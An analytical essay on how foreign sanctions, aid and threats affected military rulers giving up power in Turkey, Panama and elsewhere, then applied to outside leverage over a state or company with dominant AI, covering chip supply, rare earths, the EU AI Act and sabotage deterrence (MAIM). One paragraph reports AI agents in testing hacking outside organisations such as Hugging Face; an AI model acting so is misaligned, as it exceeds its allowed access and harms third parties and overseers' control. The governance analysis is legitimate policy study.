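General Kenan Evren seized power in Turkey on 12 September 1980, after two years of street fighting between left and right had killed thousands. The generals said from the start that they would restore elected government, as the army had done in 1961, seventeen months after an earlier coup.

European institutions treated Turkey's military rulers with moderate severity. The Council of Europe's assembly shut out Turkish delegates from 1981, though the government kept its seat in the committee of ministers. Late that year the Community blocked an aid package worth 600 million units of account. In July 1982 Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden brought a human rights case against Turkey and settled it three years later.

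Washington was much milder toward Turkey's generals. The revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made Turkey more valuable, and within six weeks of the coup Evren lifted Turkey's objection to Greece's return to NATO's military command, a large favour to the Americans. The generals depended heavily on American aid, which rose while they governed, but Washington did not make it conditional on a date for leaving power.

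Evren announced his timetable at the end of December 1981, a few weeks after the Community blocked the aid. European pressure may have hurried the announcement, but it is less likely to have produced the decision to give up power, since the generals spent the next two years arranging the transition to suit themselves. Voters approved their constitution in November 1982 by more than nine to one, and the same vote made Evren president for seven years. The generals allowed only three parties to contest the November 1983 election. The party they favoured, led by a retired general, came last, and they let the winner, Turgut Özal, form a government.

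Metinsoy's master's thesis, *International Context of Democratization* (2009), compares Turkey's generals with the Greek colonels. The comparison is sensible because both countries belonged to NATO and the Council of Europe and had association agreements with the Community. Metinsoy argues that harsh sanctions helped deprive the Greek junta of legitimacy, while milder treatment left the Turkish generals' legitimacy intact and let them keep political powers that later held back Turkish democracy.

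The comparison between Greece and Turkey suggests that harsher outside pressure does not make soldiers leave power sooner. The Greek colonels were treated more harshly than the Turkish generals but stayed for seven years, until the Cyprus disaster, while the generals left after three. The penalties on Greece were also milder than they sounded, since tariff cuts and arms sales continued. Defeat is the more obvious reason why the Greek army lost its standing and the Turkish army did not.

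Metinsoy is more persuasive about the years afterwards, arguing that outsiders failed to set credible political conditions or to assure Turkish officers that full democracy would not harm them. The officers could leave government without that assurance because they had written their own protection into the constitution, including immunity for the coup's leaders, but they would have needed the assurance to give up that protection. Voters repealed the immunity in 2010. A court sentenced Evren to life imprisonment in 2014, when he was 96, and he died the following year before his appeal was over.

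Burma's generals eventually used a similar method. They still had no foreign enemy to make them indispensable, but their 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers, and they then let a partly civilian government take over. Evidently soldiers can create for themselves some of the assurance that Bae attributes to an enemy. The powers Burma's generals kept also made it easier for them to seize the government again in 2021.

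### Noriega's refusal

Few countries have depended more on the United States than Panama did under Noriega, who ran the country from 1983 as commander of its armed forces. Panama used the US dollar as its currency, earned much of its income from the canal and international banking, and hosted more than 10,000 American troops. Noriega had worked with the CIA for years.

In June 1987 Noriega's former deputy publicly accused him of murder and election fraud, and protests broke out. The United States suspended aid that summer. In February 1988 grand juries in Miami and Tampa indicted Noriega for drug trafficking. When Panama's civilian president tried to dismiss him later that month, the legislature dismissed the president instead. Washington still recognised the dismissed president and froze Panamanian government money in American banks. In April it barred American companies from paying the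 regime, though it later granted exemptions. Banks closed for weeks because they had no dollars, and the economy shrank by more than a tenth that year.

American negotiators then offered to drop the charges against Noriega if he gave up his command in August 1988 and spent some months abroad. A clear personal reward like this should induce a ruler to leave. Noriega appeared close to accepting, but the talks collapsed on 25 May, reportedly after he said he needed more time to persuade his officers.

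Noriega also had reason to doubt the promise to drop the charges. The Senate had voted overwhelmingly against dropping them, and Vice President George Bush, who was running for president and might be in office within months, had also declared his opposition. A later administration could have looked for new charges once Noriega had given up power. Marcos was indicted five months after the talks failed, too late to influence Noriega, but the indictment suggests that this fear was reasonable.

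Noriega's army was divided. Officers tried to overthrow him in March 1988 and failed, and he purged those he distrusted. He later annulled a presidential election that the opposition had clearly won. In October 1989 Major Moisés Giroldi held him prisoner for several hours until loyal units arrived. American forces blocked some roads but did little else, and Noriega had Giroldi killed. On 20 December 1989 some 27,000 American troops attacked. Noriega surrendered two weeks later, and a court in Miami sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

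The choice model can explain his refusal. Suppose he thought he had a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, so that staying was worth 85. If fear of an American prison cut the value of leaving from 30 to 10, the outside penalty for staying would have to exceed 75 to make him leave, compared with 55 for a ruler who could retire safely. The sanctions did enormous damage, but most of it fell on shopkeepers, civil servants and bankers, many of whom already wanted him gone.

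In Panama, dependence on the United States and a public American demand to leave were not enough to make Noriega give up power. He had been an American ally, his country could not replace the dollar, and Washington had called for his departure for two years. Adesnik and McFaul could fairly reply that he was no longer an ally by 1988 and that American politicians contradicted one another over the charges.

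### Dependence, legal danger and the army

In these cases, a country's dependence on foreign powers is a better indicator of how much outsiders could have done than of how its rulers behaved. Panama was the most dependent, yet its rulers held out. Turkey was also heavily dependent, and its generals left even though their main patron barely pressed them. Burma's lack of foreign ties helps explain why its army received no serious foreign warning before the killings.

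The risk of prosecution distinguishes Marcos from Noriega fairly well, since Noriega had been indicted and Marcos had not when he left power. It also fits Turkey, where the generals gave themselves immunity. But it cannot be decisive by itself. Chilean officers feared prosecution in the Letelier case, yet most of them accepted defeat, and Marcos would probably have fallen within days even without an offer of exile.

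Unity in the army is harder to interpret, because a united army may leave power, as Turkey's did, or keep it, as Burma's did. Divisions in the army brought Marcos down within four days, but Panama's rebels were too few and lost twice. It is more useful to ask whether the commanders with most of the troops were willing to fight for the ruler. They were willing in Burma and Panama, but not in the Philippines or, as far as the evidence shows, in South Korea and Chile. No outside warning in these cases clearly succeeded where those commanders were willing to fight. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the countries are few and differ in many ways, and it does not show how far foreigners helped to make commanders unwilling.

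| Country | Dependence on the outside power | Threat or reward | Split in the forces | Safety after exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1974 | High for trade and loans | Community freeze since 1967 | Senior commanders turned to civilians during the Cyprus crisis | None; leaders imprisoned | Exit after military disaster |
| Turkey, 1980–83 | High for arms and aid | Community blocked aid; American aid rose | None visible | Immunity and powers the generals wrote themselves | Exit on the generals' timetable |
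| Philippines, 1986 | High for aid and arms | Warning over military aid; exile in Hawaii | Open revolt by senior figures | Immediate refuge, but an American indictment in 1988 | Marcos fled |
| South Korea, 1987 | High for defence | Vague warning of strain in the alliance | Commanders reluctant to use force | Chosen successor won; Chun and Roh later imprisoned | Regime accepted a direct election |
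| Burma, 1988 | Low | No serious threat beforehand; aid cuts afterwards | Too small to matter | No credible assurance | Army killed thousands and stayed |
| Chile, 1988 | Moderate, mainly for loans | Vague warning of damaged relations | Other commanders refused Pinochet emergency powers | Amnesty and continued command of the army | Exit in March 1990 |
| Panama, 1987–89 | Very high | Heavy sanctions; offer to drop charges | Two failed coups | Offered, but hard to believe | Noriega stayed until the invasion |

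## Statistical studies of foreign pressure on dictatorships

By one count, 49 of the 96 transitions to democracy between 1945 and 2010 came from military regimes in which a group of senior officers governed together. When such a regime broke down, democracy followed about 60 per cent of the time, more often than after any other kind of dictatorship. Military rulers therefore leave fairly often anyway, so foreign pressure has had an effect only if it made them leave more often or sooner.

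### How often military regimes end anyway

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz dated the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and recorded how they fell and what replaced them. They call a regime military only if other officers can constrain the leader. If he decides alone, they call it personalist, even if he is a general. Military regimes in this sense ended at a rate of about 13 per cent a year.

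Suppose a foreign government presses ten military regimes for five years and the pressure has no effect. At a breakdown rate of 13 per cent a year, about half of the regimes will end anyway (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). If 60 per cent of those breakdowns lead to democracy, about three of the ten countries will become democracies, and the pressure will appear to have worked there.

This calculation is rough because it treats the risk as the same every year. The 13 per cent is also an average over regimes with and without foreign pressure, so the rate without pressure may be lower. The definition of military rule matters too, because another data set that counts every ruler who has ever served in the armed forces contains more than twice as many country-years of military rule. Pinochet is hard to classify under the stricter definition, since he dominated his government but still needed his colleagues'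 signatures in October 1988.

According to Geddes and colleagues, fewer than one in five dictatorships that fell to a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. They call the first group of endings "coerced", whether or not foreign threats played a part, so a dictator who holds an honest election because he fears losing a loan counts as uncoerced. The figures give outsiders some reason to press for a vote rather than encourage a coup, though countries where rulers were willing to negotiate may have been easier to democratise anyway. Portugal, where a coup led to democracy within two years, is one of the exceptions.

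The same data give some indication of what a ruler can expect after he leaves power. The table gives the share of leaders who avoided exile, prison and death when their regime collapsed.

| Type of regime | A new dictatorship followed | Democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Dominant party | 36% | 80% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

These figures suggest that a general who is bound to lose power should prefer to lose it in an election. But they cover only what happened to leaders immediately after they left office, so Chun and Pinochet, whom police arrested years later, would count as safe. The table also cannot show that democracy protected rulers, because those who already expected to be safe had less reason to resist it.

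### What a list of sanctions leaves out

Most statistical research on foreign pressure is about economic sanctions, because researchers can find out when a government imposed them. Finding every threat is much harder, and governments do not have to carry out threats that work.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An outside power threatens 100 dictators with sanctions unless they hold honest elections, and leaves 100 similar dictators alone. Fifteen of the dictators it leaves alone lose power anyway. Thirty of those it threatens give way at once. The outside power punishes the other 70, and 7 of them eventually leave.

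| Group | Rulers | Left power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 100 | 37 | 37% |
| Never threatened | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Sanctioned | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Not sanctioned | 130 | 45 | 35% |

The top two rows show that the policy more than doubled the share of rulers who left. The bottom two rows sort the same 200 rulers by whether the outside power imposed sanctions, which is all that many data sets record. With only that information, a researcher would find that sanctioned rulers were less than a third as likely to leave as the others, and might conclude that sanctions help dictators stay in power.

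Selection can also make sanctions look more effective than they are. Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman, in *Not All Dictators Are Equal* (2015), studied which authoritarian governments the United States and the European Union sanctioned between 1990 and 2010 for offences against democracy. Coups were the most likely trigger, and vulnerable regimes were sanctioned more often than stable ones. A government that has just seized power may be unstable, and many juntas promise elections in their first weeks, so some of these rulers would have left soon even without sanctions.

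Researchers can partly correct for both problems by comparing countries with similar incomes, growth and institutions, but they can't observe how sure a ruler is that his army will obey him. In the choice model, that belief largely determines whether he gives way, and a foreign government's guess about the belief may determine whether that government threatens him. The remaining bias could therefore make pressure look either more or less effective than it is, and a larger sample would not remove it.

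### Sanctions and the type of regime

In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright tested whether sanctions shorten dictators' time in office, using data on sanctions episodes and authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997. They compared rulers who were under sanctions with rulers who were not, and separated orderly changes of leader from irregular ones such as coups. Sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power in either way, but had little effect on the survival of leaders in military and single-party regimes. They argue that personalist rulers depend more on foreign aid and income from natural resources to pay their supporters, so outsiders can hurt the supporters they need.

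This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to push a junta from power with sanctions. However, the outcome measured was the fall of leaders, which is not the same as the military leaving power. More than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that collapsed did so through some kind of force, and personalist regimes were the least likely to give way to democracy. Sanctions may therefore work best against personalist rulers, even though their fall is the least likely to bring in an elected government.

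Geddes and colleagues, including Wright, are more hopeful about influencing military rulers. They suggest that an outsider might nudge a military or dominant-party regime towards democracy by cutting aid, but would probably also have to offer a personalist ruler safe exile. The advice about exile fits the case of Marcos, but the advice about aid seems to conflict with Wright's earlier finding. Both could be right if aid cuts change how officers leave without making them leave sooner, but neither study shows this.

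Previous research had found that sanctions reduced democracy in the countries they hit. Von Soest and Wahman suspected that this result lumped together sanctions with very different aims, since a government punished over nuclear weapons or terrorism cannot get relief by holding an election. For *Are Democratic Sanctions Really Counterproductive?* (2015), they therefore coded the stated goal of each sanction imposed on authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010.

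Sanctions did not generally raise the level of democracy, but those explicitly aimed at democracy were associated with higher levels of it and with a greater chance that the leader or regime would change. This supports the idea that outsiders should state their political conditions clearly and lift the sanctions once the ruler meets them.

The result is still a correlation, and the way governments choose which countries to sanction makes it very hard to infer cause. Sanctions often follow a coup, and a coup sharply lowers a country's democracy score. If the soldiers hold elections two years later, as they might have done without sanctions, the score recovers while the sanctions are in force or soon after. A fair comparison would need similar coups that drew no sanctions, but these often occurred in countries that the West had strategic reasons not to punish.

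The older studies also provide little evidence about the penalties governments now prefer, which target particular people and companies. The American list of sanctioned people and companies has more than 20,000 entries, and the European Union has more than 40 sanctions programmes, many of which name individuals. Researchers have rarely tested whether freezing particular officers' accounts makes them desert a dictator.

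### Membership and lesser rewards

In *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (2008), Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz compared levels of democracy in 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004 with the rewards the European Union was offering each country. They also accounted for economic development and contacts across borders, which might have spread democracy without any bargaining.

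They found a strong effect, which held up under different tests, where the Union offered a credible prospect of membership in return for political reform. Partnership and cooperation agreements without that prospect did not reliably help. These results are close to what the external incentives model predicts, and the weak effect of lesser agreements matches the Community's experience with Spain in 1970 and Portugal in 1972.

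The Union offered membership to European countries, several of which had already held free elections, but not to Morocco or Egypt, which had no prospect of joining. So controls for income and trade may not capture everything that made Hungary more likely than Egypt to become a democracy. Comparing a country before and after an offer is more informative than comparing different countries, although the Union could also time its offers to reward reforms already under way.

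This evidence also bears only indirectly on whether military rulers leave power. Few of the 36 countries had military rulers, and a democracy score can rise because courts or newspapers become freer under a government that was already civilian. The study therefore strengthens the case that accession helped civilians in Greece, Portugal and Spain secure democracy, but it does not show whether accession could have persuaded Franco or the Greek colonels to leave.

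### Aid and the rotating presidency

As with sanctions, the effect of foreign aid is hard to isolate, because donors often give more to governments that are already reforming. In *Foreign Aid, Human Rights and Democracy Promotion*, Marinov and Carnegie (2017) therefore used changes in aid that were unrelated to the recipient's behavior. These changes were linked to the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which rotates among member governments every six months.

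*Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation* (Iannantuoni 2021) explains the design in detail. The country that holds the presidency from July to December chairs the meetings on the next year's budget and can use its position to steer aid, perhaps towards its former colonies. France held the presidency in the second half of 2008. If it secured more aid for Senegal, the money would arrive in 2009, and any effect on Senegalese politics could appear in 2010. The order of rotation had been set in advance, so France's presidency did not depend on anything Senegal's government did in 2008.

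The calculation has two stages:

1. Estimate how much more aid a country gets in the year after its former coloniser holds the autumn presidency. Compare it with other former colonies in the same year and with its own aid in other years.
2. Take only the part of its aid that the presidency predicts, and estimate how democracy and human rights in the following year vary with it.

In the simplest case this comes down to a division:

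effect of aid = (change in the rights score after the presidency) ÷ (change in aid after the presidency)

If former colonies received 20 per cent more aid after their former coloniser held the presidency and then scored 0.2 points higher on a rights scale, researchers using this method would attribute the higher score to the extra aid. Statisticians call this an instrumental variable design, with the presidency as the instrument. The design works only if the presidency affects the recipient country's politics solely through aid. A skeptic could object that a former coloniser holding the presidency might also give the country more diplomatic attention.

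Marinov and Carnegie found that the presidency brought former colonies considerably more aid, and that this aid improved human rights. In the abstract of an earlier version with Peter Aronow, which the economist Chris Blattman posted on his blog, they reported positive effects on several measures of rights and governance, but said these did not last long after the extra aid ended. A government that eases repression while it receives extra aid and tightens it afterwards behaves much as Pinochet did over the state of siege.

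Iannantuoni repeated the analysis in a conference paper marked as preliminary and got less encouraging results. Some former colonisers did not give their old colonies more when they held the presidency, and some former colonies did not gain. She confirmed an improvement on one index, which covers freedoms such as speech, assembly and voting. She found no significant improvement on a second human rights measure, which tracks abuses such as torture and killing, or on Polity, a widely used scale of democracy.

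She then widened the instrument to reflect everything that shapes a government's choice of aid recipients, and again only the same index improved. Her results suggest that the original estimate describes a narrower group of countries than the main finding implies, though they do not prove it wrong for the countries whose aid really changed. An effect that appears on only one of three measures is also a weak basis for policy.

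Even the more favourable result concerns modest changes within a regime. European aid agreements increasingly carried human rights clauses from the 1990s, so a ruler who received more aid had more to lose by violating rights, but donors were not asking him to give up power in return. Abrupt changes in aid may also do harm. *Costly Signals?*, which covers 1981 to 2013, linked shocks in democracy aid (money given specifically for elections, courts and rights) to worse human rights practices.

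### Elections after coups

The best statistical evidence that outsiders influence soldiers in particular comes from what happens after coups. *Coups and Democracy* (2014), by Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, compares successful coups before and after 1991. The great majority of the earlier coups installed rulers who stayed in power, while most of the later ones led to competitive elections. The countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold these elections.

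Marinov and Goemans attribute the change to the end of the Cold War, when Western donors no longer needed anti-communist strongmen and began to insist on elections. Their explanation is persuasive because it accounts for both the different outcomes of coups after 1991 and the effect of dependence on aid. A general change in the world's attitude to elections could explain the different outcomes, but not so easily the effect of aid. Their explanation also fits the contrast between Washington's patience with Evren in 1980 and its later pressure on military rulers.

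However, countries that depend on aid tend to be poor, with small armies and little oil, and their officers may hand over power sooner for those reasons. An election also does not necessarily end military rule, since a coup leader can leave the army and run for office. In *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016), George Derpanopoulos, Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied the aftermath of coups against dictatorships. They found that these coups led to a new dictatorship more often than to democracy, and that repression tended to increase.

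Treisman's study of rulers' mistakes does not show how often foreign pressure mattered, because pressure can contribute to a mistake as well as to a deliberate choice. Marcos, for example, called his early election while under American criticism. A researcher could reasonably code that decision as a mistake and also say that American pressure helped provoke it.

### How the case histories would look as data

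Statistical studies and case histories can lead to different conclusions because they count different things. The table compares how a data set of imposed sanctions would probably record five of the cases with what the documents and events suggest about them.

| Case | What outsiders did | Likely entry in the data | What the history suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1987 | Warned Chun but withheld nothing | Exit without sanctions | The warning probably helped to stop martial law |
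| Philippines, 1986 | Threatened to end military aid if Marcos used it against the rebels | Exit without sanctions | The threat may have restrained Marcos briefly |
| Chile, 1988 | Kept the arms ban and suspended trade preferences | Exit under sanctions | The sanctions cost little, and the commanders had their own reasons to refuse Pinochet |
| Turkey, 1980–83 | The Community blocked aid | Exit under sanctions | The generals mostly kept to their own plans |
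| Panama, 1987–89 | Imposed heavy sanctions | Sanctions without exit until the invasion | The sanctions failed |

The data would match the history well only for Panama. Sanctions would appear to have worked in Chile and Turkey, where they probably mattered little, and the American warning in Seoul would not appear at all. Five cases are too few to show how common such errors are in the full samples, but they are a good reason to distrust a small average effect, positive or negative.

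Panama also fits poorly with the finding on regime type. Noriega ran his country largely alone and depended on American money, so he should have been among the easier rulers to dislodge. But Escribà-Folch and Wright found only that such rulers are more likely to lose power under foreign pressure, so a single exception does not refute them. The Greek colonels fit their results better, since seven years of European penalties apparently did little to shorten the regime.

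The case studies and the statistics both indicate that crowds rarely remove a dictator by themselves. By one count, nonviolent mass protest removed only 7 per cent of the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012. In Seoul and Manila the crowds mattered largely because soldiers would not or could not clear them. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that outsiders can win limited concessions from a ruler more easily than they can get him to leave, though the aid studies support this only weakly. No data set measures whether army commanders were willing to fight for the ruler, so the statistics provide little evidence about a factor that seemed very important in the cases.

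### After Washington's retreat

All these findings come from periods when the United States at least sometimes pressed dictators to hold elections, which it now does much less. *The End of Autocratic Norm Adaptation?* (Bush, Donno and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first Trump administration cut money for democracy promotion and the second dismantled the US Agency for International Development and the State Department's democracy programmes. Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain have also reduced their aid for governance. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, calls the American change a sudden and dramatic turnabout. It adds that autocracies hold a substantially larger share of the world's people and economic output than ten years ago, which probably gives a ruler more choice of patrons.

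Bush and colleagues expect many liberal practices to survive in dictatorships. Rulers who first held elections to please donors have learned to use them to gather information, divide their opponents and win over rivals. Treaties and international organisations are hard to leave, and citizens used to voting may protest if a government stops holding elections. Bush and colleagues also point out that average political violence in autocracies had not returned to its 1980s level by 2024, even though closed autocracies had become harsher.

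Their argument is plausible for elections that a ruler expects to win. It gives less reason to think he will leave if he loses, because the practices most likely to survive are the ones that help him stay. The figures on violence also stop in 2024, the year before the aid agency closed, so they are no evidence of what happens without American support. Other researchers they cite already see more repression in Georgia, Hungary and Turkey.

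Even before the cuts of 2025, recent coups in West Africa had weakened the pattern that Marinov and Goemans found. Mali's neighbours imposed heavy sanctions in January 2022 and lifted them that July, after the junta promised a presidential election for February 2024. The junta postponed the vote and later gave its leader a renewable five-year term. The soldiers ruling Burkina Faso and Niger also extended their rule, and all three governments turned to Russia for military help. Gabon did hold an election within two years of its 2023 coup, but the general who had led the coup won.

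If Marinov and Goemans are right that soldiers held elections mainly because Western donors insisted, coup leaders in aid-dependent countries should now wait longer before holding them, or rig them more openly. The delay should grow much less if, as Bush and colleagues argue, elections now have domestic support. There have been too few coups since the cuts to tell which explanation is right, and the West African juntas had found another patron before Washington withdrew.

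## Outside leverage over a dominant AI power

A dominant AI power would be a state, or a company or project acting with a state, whose lead in AI is too large for any rival to match. Nobody has such a lead today. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta compete in the United States. In China, DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. A government or customer that falls out with one of these companies can usually turn to another.

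Generals give up power by handing government to civilians. The nearest equivalent for the people who control the leading AI would be to accept a vote, a court or an inspector that could overrule them. The comparison with military rulers fits a small group that had used AI to seize a state much better than it fits an elected government with a dominant AI industry. The small group would have to give up office, as Pinochet did, while the elected government might only have to accept limits on how it used that industry.

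### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. These chips also need stacks of fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A country cut off from these suppliers could keep its existing data centres running but build few new ones.

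So far Washington has mostly used this leverage itself. At American urging, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. A threat to cut off the United States would be much less credible, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on Washington for their defence, the Netherlands belongs to NATO, and ASML's machines depend on a light source developed in San Diego. The suppliers would also lose their best customers.

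The restrictions hurt China more, but they give Beijing little reason to change its behaviour if it expects them to last no matter what it does. The American arms ban on Chile had the same weakness. An offer to lift the restrictions on China in return for something specific would be a better inducement.

Dominance would probably increase this leverage at first, because a country whose growth came from AI would want far more chips. Later the leverage could shrink. Davidson imagines an American economy that produces more than half of the world's output and suddenly stops trading. Americans would have to rediscover what ASML knows, and output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level for a time. Tripling output again takes about 1.6 doublings, so the length of the setback depends on how fast the economy normally doubles:

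| Time the economy takes to double | Growth lost if output falls to a third |
|---|---|
| 30 years, roughly the recent pace | About 48 years |
| 1 year | About 19 months |
| 1 week | About 11 days |

Davidson thinks a leading AI power might accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for lasting dominance. It could also use its willingness to accept the slowdown to bargain for a trade deal that avoided it. But an economy that doubles every year must already be building chip factories and robots very quickly, which it could not do while waiting for machines from the Netherlands. An embargo would therefore do the most harm before such growth began, when the allies that control critical supplies would be least sure that they needed to cut them off.

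### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strongest magnets. China refines about 91 per cent of the world's supply, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. In October it extended the rules to more elements and, for the first time, to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Washington had long applied the same kind of rule to chips.

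Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. At the end of October he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea. China then suspended the October controls for a year. Fitzgerald reports that the United States paused tariffs and suspended its trade action against Chinese shipping. It also suspended a new rule that would have extended American export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

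The truce lasted past the end of that year only through short extensions. On 9 November 2026, a day before it was due to lapse, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* describes this as part of a broader suspension of tariffs and countermeasures while the two governments negotiated. On 24 November China also extended, to 27 January, the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on some Chinese goods. Veja's *A resposta da União Europeia às novas tarifas de Trump* reports that the rate could rise to 40 per cent if Beijing broke the truce.

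Global Rift interprets the two-month extension as a reminder that China decides whether the ban applies. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), pointed out that the new dates roughly match the expiry of the tariff deal. Her explanation is probably better. But China is still using part of its leverage, since the licences for the first seven elements and a ban on exports to American military users remain in force.

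This is good recent evidence that a supplier can change what the leading AI country does. But Washington gave up only trade measures, some just weeks old, and none of them affected who governed the United States or controlled its AI. Pinochet made a similarly limited concession when he lifted the state of siege to get development loans. Both sides were also threatening each other with tariffs, so the outcome does not show what the rare earths would have achieved alone.

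An AI leader that wanted to build millions of robots would need rare-earth magnets for their motors, so its dominance could strengthen China's position for some years. After that, the leader could use its AI to work on refining methods and on motors that need no rare earths. American officials are already urging other countries to diversify their supply, and each new Chinese restriction gives those countries another reason to do so.

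### Access to the European market

The European Union's AI Act is the closest modern equivalent of the Community's method of tying market access to political conditions. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict access to them. It can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and exclusion from Europe could cost it much more.

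So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned the security of advanced models, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

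In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers argued that the Act covers only models already on the market, while these agents had been in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Act applies once a model gets out of testing and affects the European market.

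By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, using measures from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Even the harshest of these would punish a company for unsafe conduct, and nobody in Brussels is asking OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over control of its models.

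The United States can retaliate against Europe. Trump has threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In July he announced an investigation into what he called unfair fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The tariffs his administration proposed in November would also fall on the EU, though The Straits Times' *US ready to impose tariffs on China, EU and others* attributes them to a dispute over industrial subsidies. None of these threats is known to have concerned the AI Act, but European officials would have to expect something similar if they shut out a leading American model.

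Franco's government could not retaliate in this way, and the Community still chose to keep its market open to Spain. An American AI company has a large market at home and a government that may defend it.

A dominant supplier would have even less to fear from exclusion. If several companies sell models of similar quality, the Commission can bar one and Europeans can use another. If one model is far better than the rest, barring it would put European hospitals, factories and armies at a disadvantage, and the supplier could threaten to withdraw it before the Commission acted. The Commission would have the same legal powers, but using them would hurt Europe more than the supplier.

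### Sabotage and nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under this arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would have less reason to bid for dominance because it would expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

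Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, such as having an insider degrade a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or power stations, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be fairly easy because large data centres are hard to hide and need enormous amounts of electricity. They also think states could track and control advanced chips, much as states control material for nuclear weapons.

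A credible threat of sabotage would affect a leader's choice more than any other outside inducement, because it could take away the lead. The threat depends on two assumptions that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies: that outsiders can recognise a dangerous stage of AI progress in time, and that interrupting the project at that stage would prevent superintelligence.

The first assumption is doubtful. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that detecting AI progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Rivals can watch chips and data centres, but a better training method might bring a large advance without any visible construction. Rivals could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

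Critics also doubt that the threat would remain stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that deterrence over AI would differ from nuclear deterrence, partly because the rules of engagement are far less clear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that sabotage would slow AI development but not stop it permanently. If developers could protect their projects against hacking and covert interference, missile strikes would be the only remaining means of sabotage, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. A rival might then have to choose between accepting a dominant power and risking war with it.

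Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If so, rivals will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts the proposal, and governments should make those threats as safe and predictable as they can. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does not show that the threats would work, because rulers often carry on even when they expect an enemy to attack.

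Nuclear weapons might preserve some outside leverage even after sabotage became impossible. Russia and China keep missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some would survive a first strike. A dominant AI power might find them with better sensors, or build defences good enough to stop the few that survived. Space-based interceptors would need many launches, and a Forethought podcast is partly about why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity.

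Deterrence is likely to last longer than the lead in AI would suggest. The leading state would have to be nearly certain that a disarming strike would succeed, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy its largest cities, and it could not rehearse the strike against a real opponent. The weaker state could also build more missiles or find other ways to deliver its warheads. AI analysis might make it easier to search an ocean for submarines, but the search would still be physically difficult.

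But a nuclear arsenal mainly protects its owner against conquest. Moscow could credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but it could hardly do so to make an American government accept inspectors. That threat would be even less credible than an American threat to withdraw troops from South Korea was when Chun ruled.

### What outsiders could offer

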